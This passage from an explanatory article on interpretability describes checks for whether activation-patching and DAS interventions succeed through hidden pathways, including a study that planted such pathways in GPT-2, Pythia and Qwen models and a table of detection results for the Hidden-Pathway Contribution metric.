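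Another check is to reverse the correction. If raising a stripes unit turns "dog" into "zebra", lowering it in a correctly classified zebra should make "zebra" less likely. This would expose a correction that only raises h₂, because h₂ is already zero for every real input and there is nothing to lower. But it would not expose a correction along the diagonal. Patching along the diagonal from the run with input 1 into the run with input 5 moves (h₁, h₂) from (5, 0) to (3, −2), and the output falls from 5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues patched the misleading MLP direction from each name order into the other, and it had an effect both ways.

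### Testing the checks with planted pathways

In a real network, nobody knows which corrections work for the wrong reason, so methods for detecting them are hard to evaluate. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. They set each planted unit's threshold just above the highest value that any test prompt produced, so the units stayed inactive on those prompts but an intervention could activate them. They then ran each intervention with the pathways on and off. If an intervention succeeded only with the pathways on, it had depended on them.

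The tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". To detect misleading successes without switching anything off, Liu and Chen developed Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC). They repeat the intervention while keeping each neuron in the later MLP layers within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer. If m is the answer's lead over its rival and m′ is its lead with these limits, then

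HPC = max(0, m − m′) / typical lead.

Suppose "she" leads by 3 after an intervention but trails by 1 with the limits applied, and the typical lead is 4. HPC is then (3 + 1)/4 = 1, which suggests that the answer depended heavily on unusual activity.

The table gives the AUC for separating misleading successes from genuine ones. In the "visible" pathways, at least one unit leaves its ordinary range. In the "in-range" pathways, each of 128 neurons stays within its ordinary range, and only their combination is unusual. The last column uses a version of HPC that first moves the later activations towards similar real ones.

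| Model and task | Distance from real activations, all pathways | HPC, visible | HPC, in-range | Modified HPC, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronouns | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, verbs | 0.37–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verbs | 0.47–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
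| Pythia-6.9B, verbs | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The first column is evidence against the simplest remedy. Values below 0.5 mean that misleading successes were usually closer to real activations than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small intervention may be enough when a hidden pathway helps, while a genuine change often requires a larger one. Staying close to real activations at the point of intervention therefore doesn't guarantee that later layers behave normally.

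HPC's good results on visible pathways are less impressive than they look, because HPC tests for the kind of activity that Liu and Chen planted. They describe these pathways as a sanity check and the in-range ones as the informative test. The modified version helps with most of the in-range pathways, but it is close to chance on pronouns in GPT-2 and Qwen.

When Liu and Chen ran DAS on the pronoun task with the visible pathways present, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes depended mainly on them. When they then barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal, it still succeeded in 8 to 26 per cent of cases, mostly through the planted pathways.

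Penalising unusual activity in later layers helped in GPT-2, the only model tested. On pronouns, the share of successes that depended mainly on visible pathways fell from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent. The penalty worked when there was a genuine solution to find, but when DAS couldn't use the genuine directions, at least 92 per cent of its remaining successes still depended on planted pathways.

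Liu and Chen also applied HPC to the original models, without planted pathways. Among successful standard interventions, such as patching and mean differences, at most 0.8 per cent had an HPC above 1. The main exception was Qwen on the verb task, where about 30 per cent of DAS's successes exceeded 1 when they barred it from the direction it had originally found and only the strongest one or four directions of variation. These may be natural examples of hidden pathways, but limiting neurons can also change how later layers compensate, so HPC may overstate the dependence.

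The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about visible pathways. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80 to 94 per cent of the misleading successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that used in-range pathways. HPC also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a hidden pathway that runs through attention.
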